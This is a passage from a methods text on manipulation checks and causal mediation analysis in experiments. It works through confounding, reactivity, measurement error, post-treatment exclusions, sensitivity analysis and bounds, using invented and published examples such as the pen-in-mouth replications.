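A correlation between the check response and the outcome is weaker evidence for the mechanism if it would often appear without it. As an invented example, suppose the correlation would appear in 90 of 100 experiments in which the mechanism operates and in 60 of 100 in which it does not, because people who give high ratings to one question about themselves often give high ratings to the next. A reader who began with even odds should then put the probability of the mechanism at 60 percent after seeing the correlation. If confounding were rare and the correlation appeared in only 10 of 100 experiments without the mechanism, she should put it at 90 percent. The same correlation therefore deserves more weight when the outcome is something like an observed behaviour, which shares fewer causes with a self-rating, and when the researcher has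 measured the obvious confounders in advance.

With the first set of numbers, finding no correlation is more informative than finding one. It would happen in 10 of 100 experiments with the mechanism and 40 of 100 without it, so it lowers the probability that the mechanism is present from 50 to 20 percent. But this calculation assumes that a real mechanism nearly always produces a correlation within the groups, which is not always true.

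A confounder can hide a mechanism as completely as loneliness created a false one. Let M = T + U + e as before, but let U now be shyness, which makes women more anxious and less willing to sit with strangers. Let anxiety really increase the wish for company:

Y = 0.5M − U + f

The threat raises anxiety by 1 and, entirely through anxiety, raises the wish for company by 0.5. Within a group, the covariance of M and Y is half the variance of M (1) minus the variance of U (1), which is 0. The regressions therefore give b = 0, ab = 0 and c′ = 0.5, and a researcher would report no mediation even though mediation is complete.

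A very effective treatment can also remove the correlation. If every woman in the severe group has an anxiety of 4 and every woman in the mild group has an anxiety of 2, anxiety does not vary within either group, so nobody can separate its effect from the threat's other effects. Any remaining differences in the ratings are measurement error, which should not predict who wants company.

To examine this problem, Han and Lee simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 100 participants, for each combination of settings. The state always correlated with the outcome at 0.3 or 0.5. In some settings, the treatment completely determined the state and the check measured it almost perfectly. When the check's correlation with the outcome was then set equal to the state's, only 9 or 16 percent of the experiments yielded a significant indirect effect. When the two correlations differed, every experiment yielded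 one, but its size was absurd and its sign was sometimes negative. Setting the correlations apart is artificial, since a nearly perfect measure of a state should correlate with the outcome about as strongly as the state does. The low detection rates are more useful because they come from the experiments that an experimenter would consider the most successful.

Lench and colleagues accept that treatment and check can overlap too closely for the test to work. According to Han and Lee, Lench and colleagues consider the test unnecessary when a manipulation is so effective that nobody could doubt what it changed. They do not say how a researcher would recognize such a manipulation. A high correlation between treatment and check shows only that the treatment changed whatever the check measures, and the threat may have changed curiosity just as much.

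The procedure worked better in the simulations when the treatment was weaker. With a correlation of 0.5 between treatment and state, people in the same group still differed a good deal in that state. The procedure rarely detected an indirect effect when the check was unrelated to the outcome, and detected one more often as that relation grew stronger. Han and Lee conclude that the test can be useful in such cases, but as a supplement to a pilot study that has already established what the manipulation changes.

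A missing correlation therefore counts against a mechanism when people in the same group differ in the state, the check measures those differences well, and the sample is large enough to exclude a sizeable b. It counts most when the likely confounders would have pushed the correlation in the direction the hypothesis predicts. For example, lonely women are both more anxious and keener on company, which in the worked case adds 0.5 to b whatever effect anxiety has. If an experimenter in that case found b to be 0, the true effect of a point of anxiety would have to be −0.5, meaning that anxiety made women want company less.

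## Examining the check itself: reactivity, timing, error and excluded participants

Even if nothing confounds anxiety and the wish for company, so that sequential ignorability holds, an experimenter can reach a wrong conclusion because she has only a rating of anxiety to analyse. Giving the rating may change how participants feel or what they do next, and the numbers they choose will not match their anxiety exactly.

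### When asking changes the state

Hauser and colleagues argue that a manipulation check is part of what participants experience in the experiment, as well as a measurement. A participant absorbed in a threat or a competition has to stop and consider her own feelings, and she may start to wonder why the experimenter is asking about them.

In one study, asking people about their feelings seems to have removed an effect of mood. Keltner, Locke and Audrain (1993), in *The Influence of Attributions on the Relevance of Negative Feelings*, induced moods in the laboratory and then asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. Sorrow lowered satisfaction, but Hauser and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when people were first asked about their feelings. The proposed explanation is that describing a feeling ties it to its cause, so people stop treating it as information about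 their lives in general. However, these participants had to name specific causes for their feelings, and a single rating might have had a smaller effect.

Kühnen (2010) studied ease of retrieval, the idea that people judge something partly by how easily examples of it come to mind. The effect appeared only when participants rated the difficulty of the recall task before making the judgment, so this manipulation check may have been the real treatment. The example is shaky because the effect itself is in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) concludes that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results in this literature, and the only registered replication at that time also cast doubt on the effect.

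Asking about a state may also strengthen it. Hauser and colleagues suggest that filling out a hostility scale can turn vague irritation into definite anger, but that criticizing an offensive person on the scale might equally relieve the feeling. Attention checks can also affect later answers. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz found that people who had just passed one answered reasoning problems more reflectively than people who did the problems first.

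Kassam and Mendes (2013) ran the best direct test in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, randomizing the questions along with the treatment. Some participants counted backwards in sevens or thirteens while an evaluator criticized them. The evaluator used either an annoyed and incompetent tone meant to cause anger or a warm tone meant to cause shame. A control group worked alone without criticism. Half the participants rated their emotions before and after the arithmetic, and the other half answered questions about their use of technology.

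During the next task, angered participants' hearts pumped more blood per minute than at rest. The increase was 1.74 on the researchers' measure among those who had not rated their emotions, but only 0.35 among those who had. Blood vessel resistance fell in the first group and rose in the second. Rating made no significant difference to either measure in the shame and control conditions. Each group had only 15 to 19 people. Participants who rated their emotions did so both before and after the treatment, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a check given afterwards. It does show that experimenters cannot assume that asking about an emotion leaves it unchanged, or that asking affects every emotion in the same way.

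### The camera in the pen study

In 1988, Strack, Martin and Stepper asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science* (Strack, 2017) explains that the pen was meant to keep participants from recognizing their expression as a smile and inferring that they were amused. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average rating was 5.14 in the teeth group and 4.32 in the lips group.

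In *Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016), seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment, and the average difference fell from 0.82 to 0.03 (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.16). But the laboratories had added a video camera to check that each participant held the pen in the right position, and the experimenter told participants so. Strack objected that the camera could have made people self-conscious and so interfered with the effect. The replication could not show whether this happened, because every laboratory used the camera and the protocol also changed the cartoons, the wording of the question and the amount of contact with the experimenter.

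Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018), in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, randomized whether a camera was present as well as whether participants held the pen in their teeth or lips. Without a camera, the teeth group rated the cartoons at 5.75 and the lips group at 4.92, a significant difference of 0.83. With a camera, the ratings were 5.21 and 5.15, a difference of 0.06.

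An effect can be significant in one condition and not in another without the two effects differing significantly. The relevant estimate is the difference between the effects, 0.83 − 0.06 = 0.77, which had a one-tailed p of 0.051. These figures imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 1.7, which is consistent both with the camera making no difference to the pen's effect and with the camera eliminating it. Noah and colleagues had calculated that they would need more than 120 people per condition to test this difference properly. They instead chose a sample size to detect the pen's effect in each condition, and analysed 40 to 43 people per condition.

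Later evidence has not supported the camera explanation. Phaf and Rotteveel (2023), in *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback*, cite a meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues in which the average effect of facial feedback was 0.17 standard deviations when participants knew of a recording and 0.24 when they did not, with widely overlapping intervals. These studies also differed in many other ways. Based on an exploratory reanalysis, Phaf and Rotteveel suspect that the presence of an experimenter matters more. An international collaboration that tested 3,878 people in 19 countries found that deliberately posing or mimicking a smile increased happiness, but its evidence on the pen task was less conclusive. The camera may have mattered, but a simpler possibility is that the pen has little or no effect.

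### Crossing the treatment with the check

Hauser and colleagues recommend adapting the Solomon four-group design, a method for finding out whether a test given before a treatment changes the treatment's effect. The experimenter randomizes the treatment and, separately, whether participants answer the check. The table gives invented averages for the wish for company.

| | No anxiety rating | Anxiety rating before the choice |
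|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Severe threat | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Among people who gave no rating, the severe threat raises the wish for company by 2 points, which is the effect the experimenter wanted to study. It raises it by only 0.5 among people who gave a rating. Asking for the rating increases the wish for company by 0.5 after a mild threat and reduces it by 1 after a severe one. The difference between the two threat effects, 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, is how much asking changes the effect of the threat. An experimenter who only compared everyone who gave a rating (average 3.75) with everyone who did not (average 4.0) could easily conclude that the question was harmless.

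The four-group design requires many participants. With the same total number of participants, the standard error of the difference between two treatment effects is twice that of a single treatment effect estimated from everyone. If the check halves the effect, detecting that reduction requires sixteen times as many participants as detecting the original effect. Hauser and colleagues call the design extremely rare.

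Even if the design shows that the threat has the same average effect on the wish for company whether or not participants are asked about anxiety, the relation between anxiety and the wish for company may still depend on being asked. The design cannot test this, because participants who were not asked gave no anxiety ratings. A woman who has just written that she is very anxious may choose company partly to be consistent, while one who has written that she is calm may choose to wait alone. These reactions could cancel out in the averages and still create the path from M to Y that the researcher reports.

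### Before or after the outcome

An experimenter can keep the manipulation check from influencing the outcome by asking about the participant's mental state afterwards, but then the outcome may affect the answer. This can make the state look like a mediator when it isn't one, as when people infer that they were angry from having punished someone. It can also hide a real mediator, since a person who has punished an enemy may no longer feel hostile.

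Suppose that provocation (T) raises anger (M), with M = T + e, and that anger alone leads to punishment (Y), with Y = M + f, where e and f are independent and each have a variance of 1. If each point of punishment relieves a point of anger, the anger reported afterward is M − Y, which equals −f. Both randomized groups then report the same average anger, so the check fails. Within each group, people who punished more tend to report less anger, and regressing punishment on reported anger gives b = −1. A researcher would find no sign that anger is the mechanism, even though it accounts for the whole effect.

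Delay is also a problem for attention checks, because participants tire during a long study and may fail a check at the end even though they read the treatment carefully. Hauser and colleagues cite a survey with four attention checks in which the correlations between passing one check and passing another were only 0.38 to 0.46, so a late check is weak evidence of attention during the treatment.

Fayant and colleagues call the placement of a check a puzzle for every experimenter. Experimenters can partly solve it by randomizing the order, giving the check to half of each treatment group before the outcome and to the other half after it. When they choose, people whose check comes later are in the same position as people with no check, so their outcomes fill the left-hand column of the four-group table. If people rate their anxiety differently after choosing company, the choice or the extra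 time has changed the answers, and the experimenter knows not to treat the early and late ratings as the same measure.

### Random error in the ratings

A participant who feels equally anxious on two occasions may tick 3 on one and 4 on the other. Let R be her rating, equal to her true anxiety M plus an error unrelated to anything else in the experiment. The reliability of the rating, written λ, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people:

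λ = variance of M / variance of R

Take the simplest case, in which nothing confounds M and Y:

M = aT + u

Y = c′T + bM + f

The regression can use only R. Its coefficient on R is the covariance of R and Y within a treatment group divided by the variance of R within that group. The error is unrelated to Y, so it leaves the covariance at b times the variance of M. But it enlarges the variance underneath. The result is:

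coefficient on R = b × (variance of M / variance of R) = λb

Random error does not bias a or c. The estimated indirect effect is therefore λab, and the regression assigns the rest of the total to the direct effect:

estimated direct effect = c − λab = c′ + (1 − λ)ab

If anxiety mediates the whole effect (a = 1, b = 0.5, c′ = 0) but is measured with a reliability of 0.7, the estimated indirect effect is 0.35 and the estimated direct effect is 0.15. The researcher would report partial mediation although mediation is complete. If the true direct effect were −0.1, the estimate would be +0.05, with the wrong sign.

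A researcher who knows λ can divide the coefficient on R by λ, but she needs the reliability within treatment groups. Published reliabilities often describe a whole sample, in which the treatment may add to the variation in M. In this example, if u has a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.7 within each group would be about 0.74 in two equal groups combined.

Random error can make a mediator look stronger as well as weaker when the regression contains another imperfectly measured predictor. A significant result is therefore not necessarily safe, although this arithmetic has encouraged the belief that it is. In the earlier case of the lonely women, adding loneliness to the regression reduced the false coefficient on anxiety from 0.5 to 0 only because loneliness was measured perfectly. If the measure has a reliability of 0.7, it captures only part of what anxiety and the wish for company share,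 and the regression attributes some of the rest to anxiety. The coefficient on anxiety is then 0.23, so nearly half of the false effect remains. If each point of anxiety really lowered the wish for company by 0.1, the regression would show an increase of 0.13.

Hauser and colleagues cite a similar demonstration by Cohen and Cohen, in which a reliability of 0.7 in one predictor turns a significantly negative slope into a significantly positive one. When a researcher measures both the mediator and the confounder with error, the two biases can be in opposite directions, and she cannot tell which is larger without knowing how reliable each measure is.

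### Measuring a neighbouring state

A scale can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A woman who agrees that she feels tense may be anxious, excited or annoyed, and repeating the question will not show which. An experimenter also needs to measure the plausible alternative states.

The experiment by Kassam and Mendes shows why it helps to measure rival emotions as well as the intended one. Two coders who did not know the conditions watched silent videos of the participants and rated the emotions they displayed. On anger, the anger group scored 1.59 and the control group 1.19, a significant difference that would count as a successful check. But the shame group scored 1.46, not significantly less than the anger group. On shame, the anger group scored 2.11 and the shame group 2.08, against 1.28 in the control group. Observers therefore saw as much shame in the anger group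 as in the group whose treatment was designed to cause it. The two treatments were not equivalent, because they differed in their effects on participants' opinions of the evaluator and on several measures of the heart. But a researcher who had coded only anger and compared only the anger and control groups would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Fayant and colleagues point out that each additional test of a rival state is another chance of error. With five independent measures that the treatment does not affect, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5 percent level is 23 percent. A non-significant result for a rival state is also weak reassurance if the study was small. The experimenter should report the interval for each rival state and ask whether it excludes a change large enough to explain the outcome.

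### Dropping people who fail the check

Removing participants who fail a check undoes the randomization if the check comes after the treatment. Many researchers remove them because they reason that people who missed the treatment can only add noise.

In a hypothetical experiment, two randomized groups of 100 hear either a mild or a severe threat of electric shocks. Each group contains 50 confident people, who score 4 on the wish for company, and 50 nervous people, who score 6. The threat has no effect on anyone's score. Afterwards, the experimenter asks how strong the shocks will be and drops everyone who answers wrongly. The severe threat flusters 30 of the nervous people so much that they answer wrongly. In one version of the example, everyone in the mild group answers correctly. In another, the mild description bores 30 of the confident people, who stop listening and answer wrongly.

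| People analysed | Mild threat | Severe threat | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.00 (100 people) | 5.00 (100 people) | 0 |
| Passers, if only the severe threat causes failures | 5.00 (100 people) | 4.57 (70 people) | −0.43 |
| Passers, if both threats cause failures | 5.43 (70 people) | 4.57 (70 people) | −0.86 |

The bias is largest in the last row, even though the pass rates there are identical. A researcher who finds that equal numbers failed in each group still doesn't know whether the same kinds of people failed.

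Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, list excluding participants who fail a manipulation check among the common ways researchers unwittingly distort the effects they estimate. Political scientists who searched for this practice found it in 59 articles and 36 dissertations. They looked closely at one case, a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) in which Americans read an article about a possible strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The article gave nuclear weapons a 90 percent chance of success and conventional weapons a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version. Press, Sagan and Valentino then asked participants which option the article had described as more effective, and by how much, and dropped those who answered wrongly.

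A replication with 2,733 participants kept everyone, including those who failed the manipulation check. Support for a nuclear strike rose step by step as conventional weapons became less effective, but only when the analysts dropped those who failed. In the full sample, support was practically the same at 70 and 45 percent effectiveness. Some participants had read the article, mistaken the "moderate" disadvantage of conventional weapons for a large one, and responded accordingly, so excluding them hid part of the article's effect. Failure rates were similar in the 90 and 45 percent conditions, at 6.4 and 7.5 percent, but women made up about 25 percent of those who failed in the first and 64 percent in the second.

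The effect among people who would pass under either treatment is well defined, but a researcher cannot identify those people because she sees how each person answers under only one treatment. She can still calculate limits on the effect. In the last row of the table, up to 30 of the 70 passers in each group might have failed under the other threat. Removing the 30 highest or the 30 lowest scores from each group shows that the effect could lie anywhere between −2 and 0. In the nuclear weapons replication, the corresponding limits overlapped across all the conditions and so provided very little information.

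The exception is a check given before the treatment. The treatment cannot affect answers already given, so dropping those who fail leaves two groups that still differ only by chance. The result then applies to attentive people, who may not resemble everyone else. Such a check also cannot test whether people understood the treatment, and it may make them wary. Matthew Blackwell and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for questions about background traits, which can prime participants if asked before the treatment and be affected by it if asked after.

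This problem arose repeatedly in the pen studies. Wagenmakers and colleagues tested 2,533 people and analysed 1,894, after excluding those who held the pen wrongly, did not understand the cartoons, guessed the purpose or gave extreme ratings. The experimenters learned all of this after assigning the pen position. Noah and colleagues also excluded 20 people who said they had held the pen wrongly, 8 of them in the teeth group without a camera and 3 in the teeth group with one. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with everyone included. Researchers should treat the analysis that includes everyone as the main result and report with it how many people failed in each group.

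### Pilot tests and unobtrusive measures

Hauser and colleagues prefer to run the check in a pilot study. One group receives the treatment and rates its effect on them, and a different group takes part in the main experiment without interruption. A pilot can establish that the threat raises average anxiety ratings, and it can include long questionnaires about curiosity, anger and other rival explanations. It should use people similar to the later participants and take place shortly before the experiment, since a film that frightened students twenty years ago may not frighten students now. Pilot participants may still report fear because they can see that the film was supposed to be frightening. Because nobody in the main experiment gives a rating, a pilot also cannot show whether the people who became anxious were the ones who sought company.

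An unobtrusive measure provides a value for each participant without asking them anything. The experimenter might time responses, count how often people write "we" and "I", or have observers rate facial expressions without knowing which condition each participant is in. A heart monitor that runs throughout the experiment is also less likely to draw attention to the treatment than one switched on just after it. Researchers who study language models have a similar reason to avoid asking a model whether it is being tested, since the question suggests a test.

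Less obtrusive measures can also be more ambiguous. Someone who sits far from a stranger may be hostile or shy, and a racing heart accompanies fear, anger and excitement. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by designing the situation to make one interpretation much more plausible than the others, or by combining measures that would respond differently to each state. If she succeeds, she will have a good measure of every participant's anxiety, taken at the right time and without disturbing anyone, but she still will not have assigned participants their levels of anxiety.

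## Estimating an indirect effect when the mediator is only measured

Often an analyst has data from a finished experiment that measured the mediator but did not assign it. She can still estimate the indirect effect, but the precision of her answer depends on what she assumes about why some participants had higher mediator values than others. Under the strongest assumption she gets a single number, but if she assumes only that the treatment was randomly assigned, she gets a wide range.

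An invented version of Schachter's experiment shows how much each assumption contributes. M is 1 if a woman is anxious and 0 if she is calm, and Y is 1 if she chooses company. The table gives the share of each randomized group with each combination of M and Y, and the groups are large enough to make chance error negligible.

| | Severe threat (T = 1) | Mild threat (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, chooses company | 0.50 | 0.20 |
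| Calm, chooses company | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Anxious, waits alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Calm, waits alone | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The severe threat raises the share who choose company from 0.30 to 0.60, so the total effect is 0.30. It also raises the share who are anxious from 0.30 to 0.60.

### The estimate under sequential ignorability

Suppose first that anxiety is as good as randomly assigned among women who heard the same threat. For a mediator with separate values, the general estimator of Imai and colleagues is then:

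Indirect effect at t = sum over m of E(Y | M = m, T = t) × [P(M = m | T = 1) − P(M = m | T = 0)]

E is an average and P is a proportion. When the mediator has two values, the formula reduces to the effect of the threat on anxiety multiplied by the difference in choices between anxious and calm women under threat t.

In the severe group, 0.50/0.60 = 83.3 percent of the anxious women choose company, against 0.10/0.40 = 25 percent of the calm ones. The indirect effect at T = 1 is therefore (0.60 − 0.30) × (0.833 − 0.25) = 0.175. The threat raises the choice of company by 30 percentage points, of which 17.5 pass through anxiety and 12.5 are a direct effect. The same calculation in the mild group gives an indirect effect at T = 0 of 0.30 × (0.667 − 0.143) = 0.157, so the analyst has to say which indirect effect she is reporting.

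If anxiety is as good as random only among women with the same background traits, the analyst does the calculation separately for each combination of traits and averages the results. With many traits, she needs two models, one predicting the mediator from treatment and traits, and the other predicting the outcome from treatment, mediator and traits. For each participant, she draws a mediator value from the first model under each treatment. She then uses the second model to predict the outcome at both values while holding the treatment at t, and averages the differences. She repeats the whole procedure on resampled data to get a confidence interval. Neither model has to be linear, so the method works for yes-or-no outcomes too.

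Confidence intervals can be unreliable in small samples. In simulations by Imai and colleagues, the 95 percent interval from the version without models contained the true indirect effect at T = 0 only 82 percent of the time with 50 participants and 92 percent with 500. Intervals from correctly specified models contained it 92 percent of the time with 50 participants and 95 percent with 500, but an analyst with real data does not know that her models are correct.

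### Choosing the background traits

The most useful traits are those that affect both the mediator and the outcome, as loneliness did in the earlier case where anxiety had no effect. Ratings of anxiety and sociability taken before the threat are good candidates because they capture many lasting differences between people, though asking for them may alert participants to the purpose of the study. The analyst should leave out anything the treatment could have changed, such as belief in the investigator.

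Adjusting for every available trait can make the estimate worse. In the case of the lonely women, anxiety was T + U + e and the wish for company was 0.5T + U + f, where U was loneliness. Suppose that e depends only on how much coffee each woman drank, and that coffee affects nothing but anxiety. If the analyst adjusts for coffee but has not measured loneliness, all the remaining differences in anxiety within a group come from loneliness. The coefficient b then rises from 0.5 to 1, and so does the false indirect effect. Adjusting for a trait that affects only the outcome would leave b at 0.5 and reduce the noise. Predicting the mediator well is therefore not enough reason to adjust for a trait, and the analyst needs some knowledge of the subject to decide which traits plausibly affect the outcome.

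It is hard to be confident that a list of traits is complete. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025), a comparison of estimators, describes the assumptions as "extremely strong", stronger than those of ordinary causal inference from observational data, and says analysts should state them clearly. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) offers some help with a test of conditions that together imply a form of sequential ignorability. An analyst who uses the test still has to defend those conditions. The form of ignorability they imply is enough to identify the controlled direct effect, but when treatment and mediator interact, subtracting that effect from the total effect does not give the indirect effect.

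### How strong a confounder would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change her conclusion, instead of assuming that none exists. Imai and colleagues start from the earlier regression equations for the mediator and the outcome, but let a, b and c′ stand for the true causal effects. The error in each equation then contains every other influence on that variable, and the sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between the two errors. This correlation is zero under sequential ignorability, positive if an unmeasured trait raises both anxiety and the wish for company, and negative if the trait raises one and lowers the other.

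For any assumed value of ρ, the indirect effect is:

Indirect effect = a × (σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the outcome and the mediator within a treatment group, and r is their correlation within that group. The analyst can estimate everything except ρ. The formula gives the usual product ab when ρ = 0, and it gives zero only when ρ = r.

For the lonely women, a is 1, both standard deviations are √2 and r is 0.5, so the formula becomes 0.5 − ρ√(0.75/(1 − ρ²)).

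| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.35 | 0.85 |

The estimate reaches zero at ρ = 0.5, which is also the true value of ρ. Anxiety has no effect in this case, so the two errors are U + e and U + f, and their correlation is 0.5. An analyst who knew ρ would correctly estimate an indirect effect of zero.

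She cannot learn it from the data, because every row of the table fits them equally well. Within the treatment groups she observes the variance of the mediator, the variance of the outcome and their covariance. That gives her three numbers to determine four unknowns: b, the variances of the two errors, and ρ. Correlating the residuals of the fitted regressions does not reveal ρ, because least squares makes the residuals of the outcome regression uncorrelated with both T and M. The correlation is therefore always zero, however strong the confounding. Imai and colleagues prove that without sequential ignorability the data allow any ρ between −1 and 1, and that the indirect effect could then be any number.

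### Judging whether that strength is plausible

A correlation between errors is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express ρ in terms of a single confounder. The square of ρ equals the share of the mediator's error variance that the confounder explains, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. Loneliness explains half of each, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5. A confounder that explained less than a quarter of either error variance could not bring this estimate to zero, even if it explained all of the other.

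Measured traits help in judging how strong an unmeasured one would have to be. If previous sociability explains 10 percent of the error variance in both measures, leaving it out would produce a ρ of about 0.1. An unmeasured trait would have to explain five times as much of each to bring ρ to 0.5. This comparison is reassuring only if the analyst measured traits that seemed likely to matter. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), which is about treatment effects in general, contrasts two studies with nearly identical sensitivity statistics. The treatment's partial R² with the outcome is 0.81 in both, but the measured covariate strongly predicts the outcome in one study and barely predicts it in the other. Readers therefore need to see how much the measured traits explained as well as the sensitivity value.

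A high break-even value is weak reassurance by itself, because it is the correlation between mediator and outcome within the groups, which confounding may have produced. If the variance of loneliness rose to 4, the break-even value in the worked case would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The result would look more robust, but anxiety would still have no effect on the outcome.

The likely direction of confounding also matters. In the experiment with two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally, Imai and colleagues estimated an indirect effect of −0.51 through concern about public order (95 percent interval from −0.97 to −0.05). The estimate reaches zero at ρ = −0.68, so a confounder would have to push the mediator and the outcome in opposite directions to overturn the conclusion. Conservative ideology would make ρ positive and would tend to hide this mechanism. The interval includes zero once ρ falls to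 −0.49, so that is the safer figure to report.

Much of this robustness may come from the linear equations. Imai and colleagues also analyzed the newscast data without the linear model, using a binary treatment, mediator and outcome. There are then 16 types of person, defined by the outcome they would show under each combination of treatment and mediator. The new sensitivity parameter limits how much the share of any one type can differ between people with high and low mediator values in the same treatment group. Allowing a difference of about 0.02 was enough to make the sign of the indirect effect uncertain. The two parameters are not directly comparable, but Imai and colleagues warn that assumptions about functional form could account for a significant part of what readers credit to the data.

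Recent methods try to avoid this dependence. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, replace ρ with two settings and do not require linear equations. The first, k, is the largest share of the leftover variation in the outcome that a confounder may explain. The second, g, limits how far the confounder's distribution among people with a given mediator value may differ from its distribution among otherwise similar people in the same treatment group. A g of 1.1 means that no value of the confounder may be more than 1.1 times as common. Each treatment group can then contribute a bias of at most:

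σ√(k(g − 1))

where σ is the typical leftover standard deviation of the outcome.

Ohnishi and Li applied this to 265 respondents in the immigration experiment by Brader and colleagues, using perceived harm from immigration on a scale from 2 to 8 as the outcome. The estimated indirect effect through negative feeling was about 0.59, and σ was about 1.47. With k = 0.25 and g = 1.1, the combined limit on the bias is roughly 2 × 1.47 × √0.025 = 0.46, so the effect stays positive. Raising k to 0.5 raises the limit to about 0.66, so the effect could be zero. With g = 1.25, it could be zero even at k = 0.25. These are worst cases, in which the confounder distorts the estimate in the most damaging direction at every mediator value. A modest confounder could therefore account for the finding, although this analysis does not show that one exists.

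*MediPFN* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning estimator, uses a simpler limit on the bias that suits the binary table. The bias is at most the confounder's largest effect on the outcome multiplied by the largest difference in its prevalence between treatment groups at the same mediator value. Suppose loneliness raises the chance of choosing company by 50 percentage points among women with the same threat and anxiety. To produce the whole estimate of 0.175, its prevalence would have to differ by 35 points between equally anxious women in the two groups. Someone who knows the participants can reasonably argue about whether that is likely. All these analyses cover only confounders that exist before the treatment, not a state that the threat itself creates.

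### Bounds from random assignment alone

The analyst can also drop every assumption about the mediator and calculate the full range of indirect effects that fit the data. In the formula that Imai and colleagues published in 2013, building on work by Arvid Sjölander, P₁₀₁ is the share with Y = 1 and M = 0 in the group with T = 1, and the other subscripts follow the same order. The indirect effect at T = 1 is no lower than the largest of:

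−P₀₀₁ − P₀₁₁ = −0.40

−P₀₁₁ − P₀₁₀ − P₁₁₀ = −0.40

−P₀₀₀ − P₀₀₁ − P₁₀₀ = −1.00

and no higher than the smallest of:

P₁₀₁ + P₁₁₁ = 0.60

P₀₁₀ + P₁₁₀ + P₁₁₁ = 0.80

P₀₀₀ + P₁₀₀ + P₁₀₁ = 0.80

It therefore lies between −0.40 and 0.60. No narrower range is possible without another assumption.

The range includes zero whatever the table contains, because every lower limit in the formula is minus a sum of proportions and every upper limit is a sum of proportions. An example also shows why. Suppose each woman who heard the severe threat would have made the same choice at any level of anxiety. Of every 100 women, 60 would choose company, 50 of them anxious, and 40 would wait alone, 10 of them anxious. This reproduces the severe column exactly, although anxiety affects nobody's choice. The same construction works for any table.

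The extreme values require strange populations. For the indirect effect to be −0.40, the severe threat would have to make 60 women in 100 anxious and calm another 30 who would have been anxious after the mild one. An analyst may reasonably assume that a severe threat never calms anyone. Under that assumption, exactly 30 women in 100 are anxious after the severe threat but would have been calm after the mild one, and only they can have an indirect effect. The effect is largest, at 0.30, if all 30 choose company and would have waited alone if calm. It is smallest, at −0.10, if the 10 anxious women who wait alone are all among the 30 and all 30 would have chosen company if calm. This range is much narrower but still includes zero.

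*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) discusses a useful intermediate case. The analyst assumes that nothing unmeasured connects a woman's anxiety under a threat with her potential choices under the same threat, but leaves open how her anxiety under the mild threat relates to her choices under the severe one. In the binary table, this assumption puts the indirect effect between 0.05 and 0.47. The whole range is now positive, so the doubt about the effect's sign comes from ordinary confounding and not from the untestable link between the two threats.

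Breum and colleagues recommend reporting the point estimate with both ranges, and illustrate this with a trial that assigned infants to eat or avoid peanuts. Among 530 infants, avoidance raised the risk of peanut allergy from 0.019 to 0.137, a difference of 0.118. The estimated direct effect, the part that did not pass through an antibody ratio, was 0.066. Assuming no ordinary confounding, the direct effect could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about a quarter. Assuming only random assignment, it could lie anywhere from −0.322 to 0.413. The authors warn that splitting the antibody ratio into high and low may itself have made the bounds invalid. The same problem arises when a researcher turns a five-point anxiety rating into "anxious" and "calm".

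They also examine a newer definition of the indirect effect, based on a hypothetical split of the treatment into one component that works only through the mediator and another that works only outside it. With unmeasured confounding, the bounds on this "separable" effect are identical to those under the older definition, so changing the definition does not narrow them. *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) extends Sjölander's bounds to experiments in which some people do not take the treatment assigned to them.

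### Testing a claim of complete mediation

A randomized experiment can sometimes refute the claim that the treatment's whole effect passed through a mediator. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) presents a test of this claim that makes no assumption about why people differ in the mediator, though its simplest form assumes that the treatment moves the mediator in only one direction.

If the severe threat never calms anyone, every woman who is calm after it would also have been calm after the mild one. Under complete mediation, the threat cannot have changed these women's choices. The share of women who are both calm and choose company therefore cannot be larger in the severe group than in the mild group. If the share were 0.20 in the severe group and 0.10 in the mild group, the threat would have to affect some women's choices by another route.

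The binary table passes the test. Moving 30 women in 100 from "calm, waits alone" to "anxious, chooses company" turns the mild column into the severe one, so complete mediation fits the data perfectly. The construction above showed that no mediation fits them equally well. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the mediator matters, though failing it can be informative.

Kwon and Roth reanalysed an experiment in which some Saudi men learned that other men were more open to women working outside the home than they had thought. This made them more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and the wives later applied for more jobs. Their test rejected the claim that the sign-ups explained the whole effect. Among women whose husbands would not have signed them up in either condition, the information led at least 11 percent to apply for jobs. Sign-ups are easy to record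 accurately. If the mediator were an anxiety rating, the test could also reject because the rating missed part of the change in anxiety.

### What the report should contain

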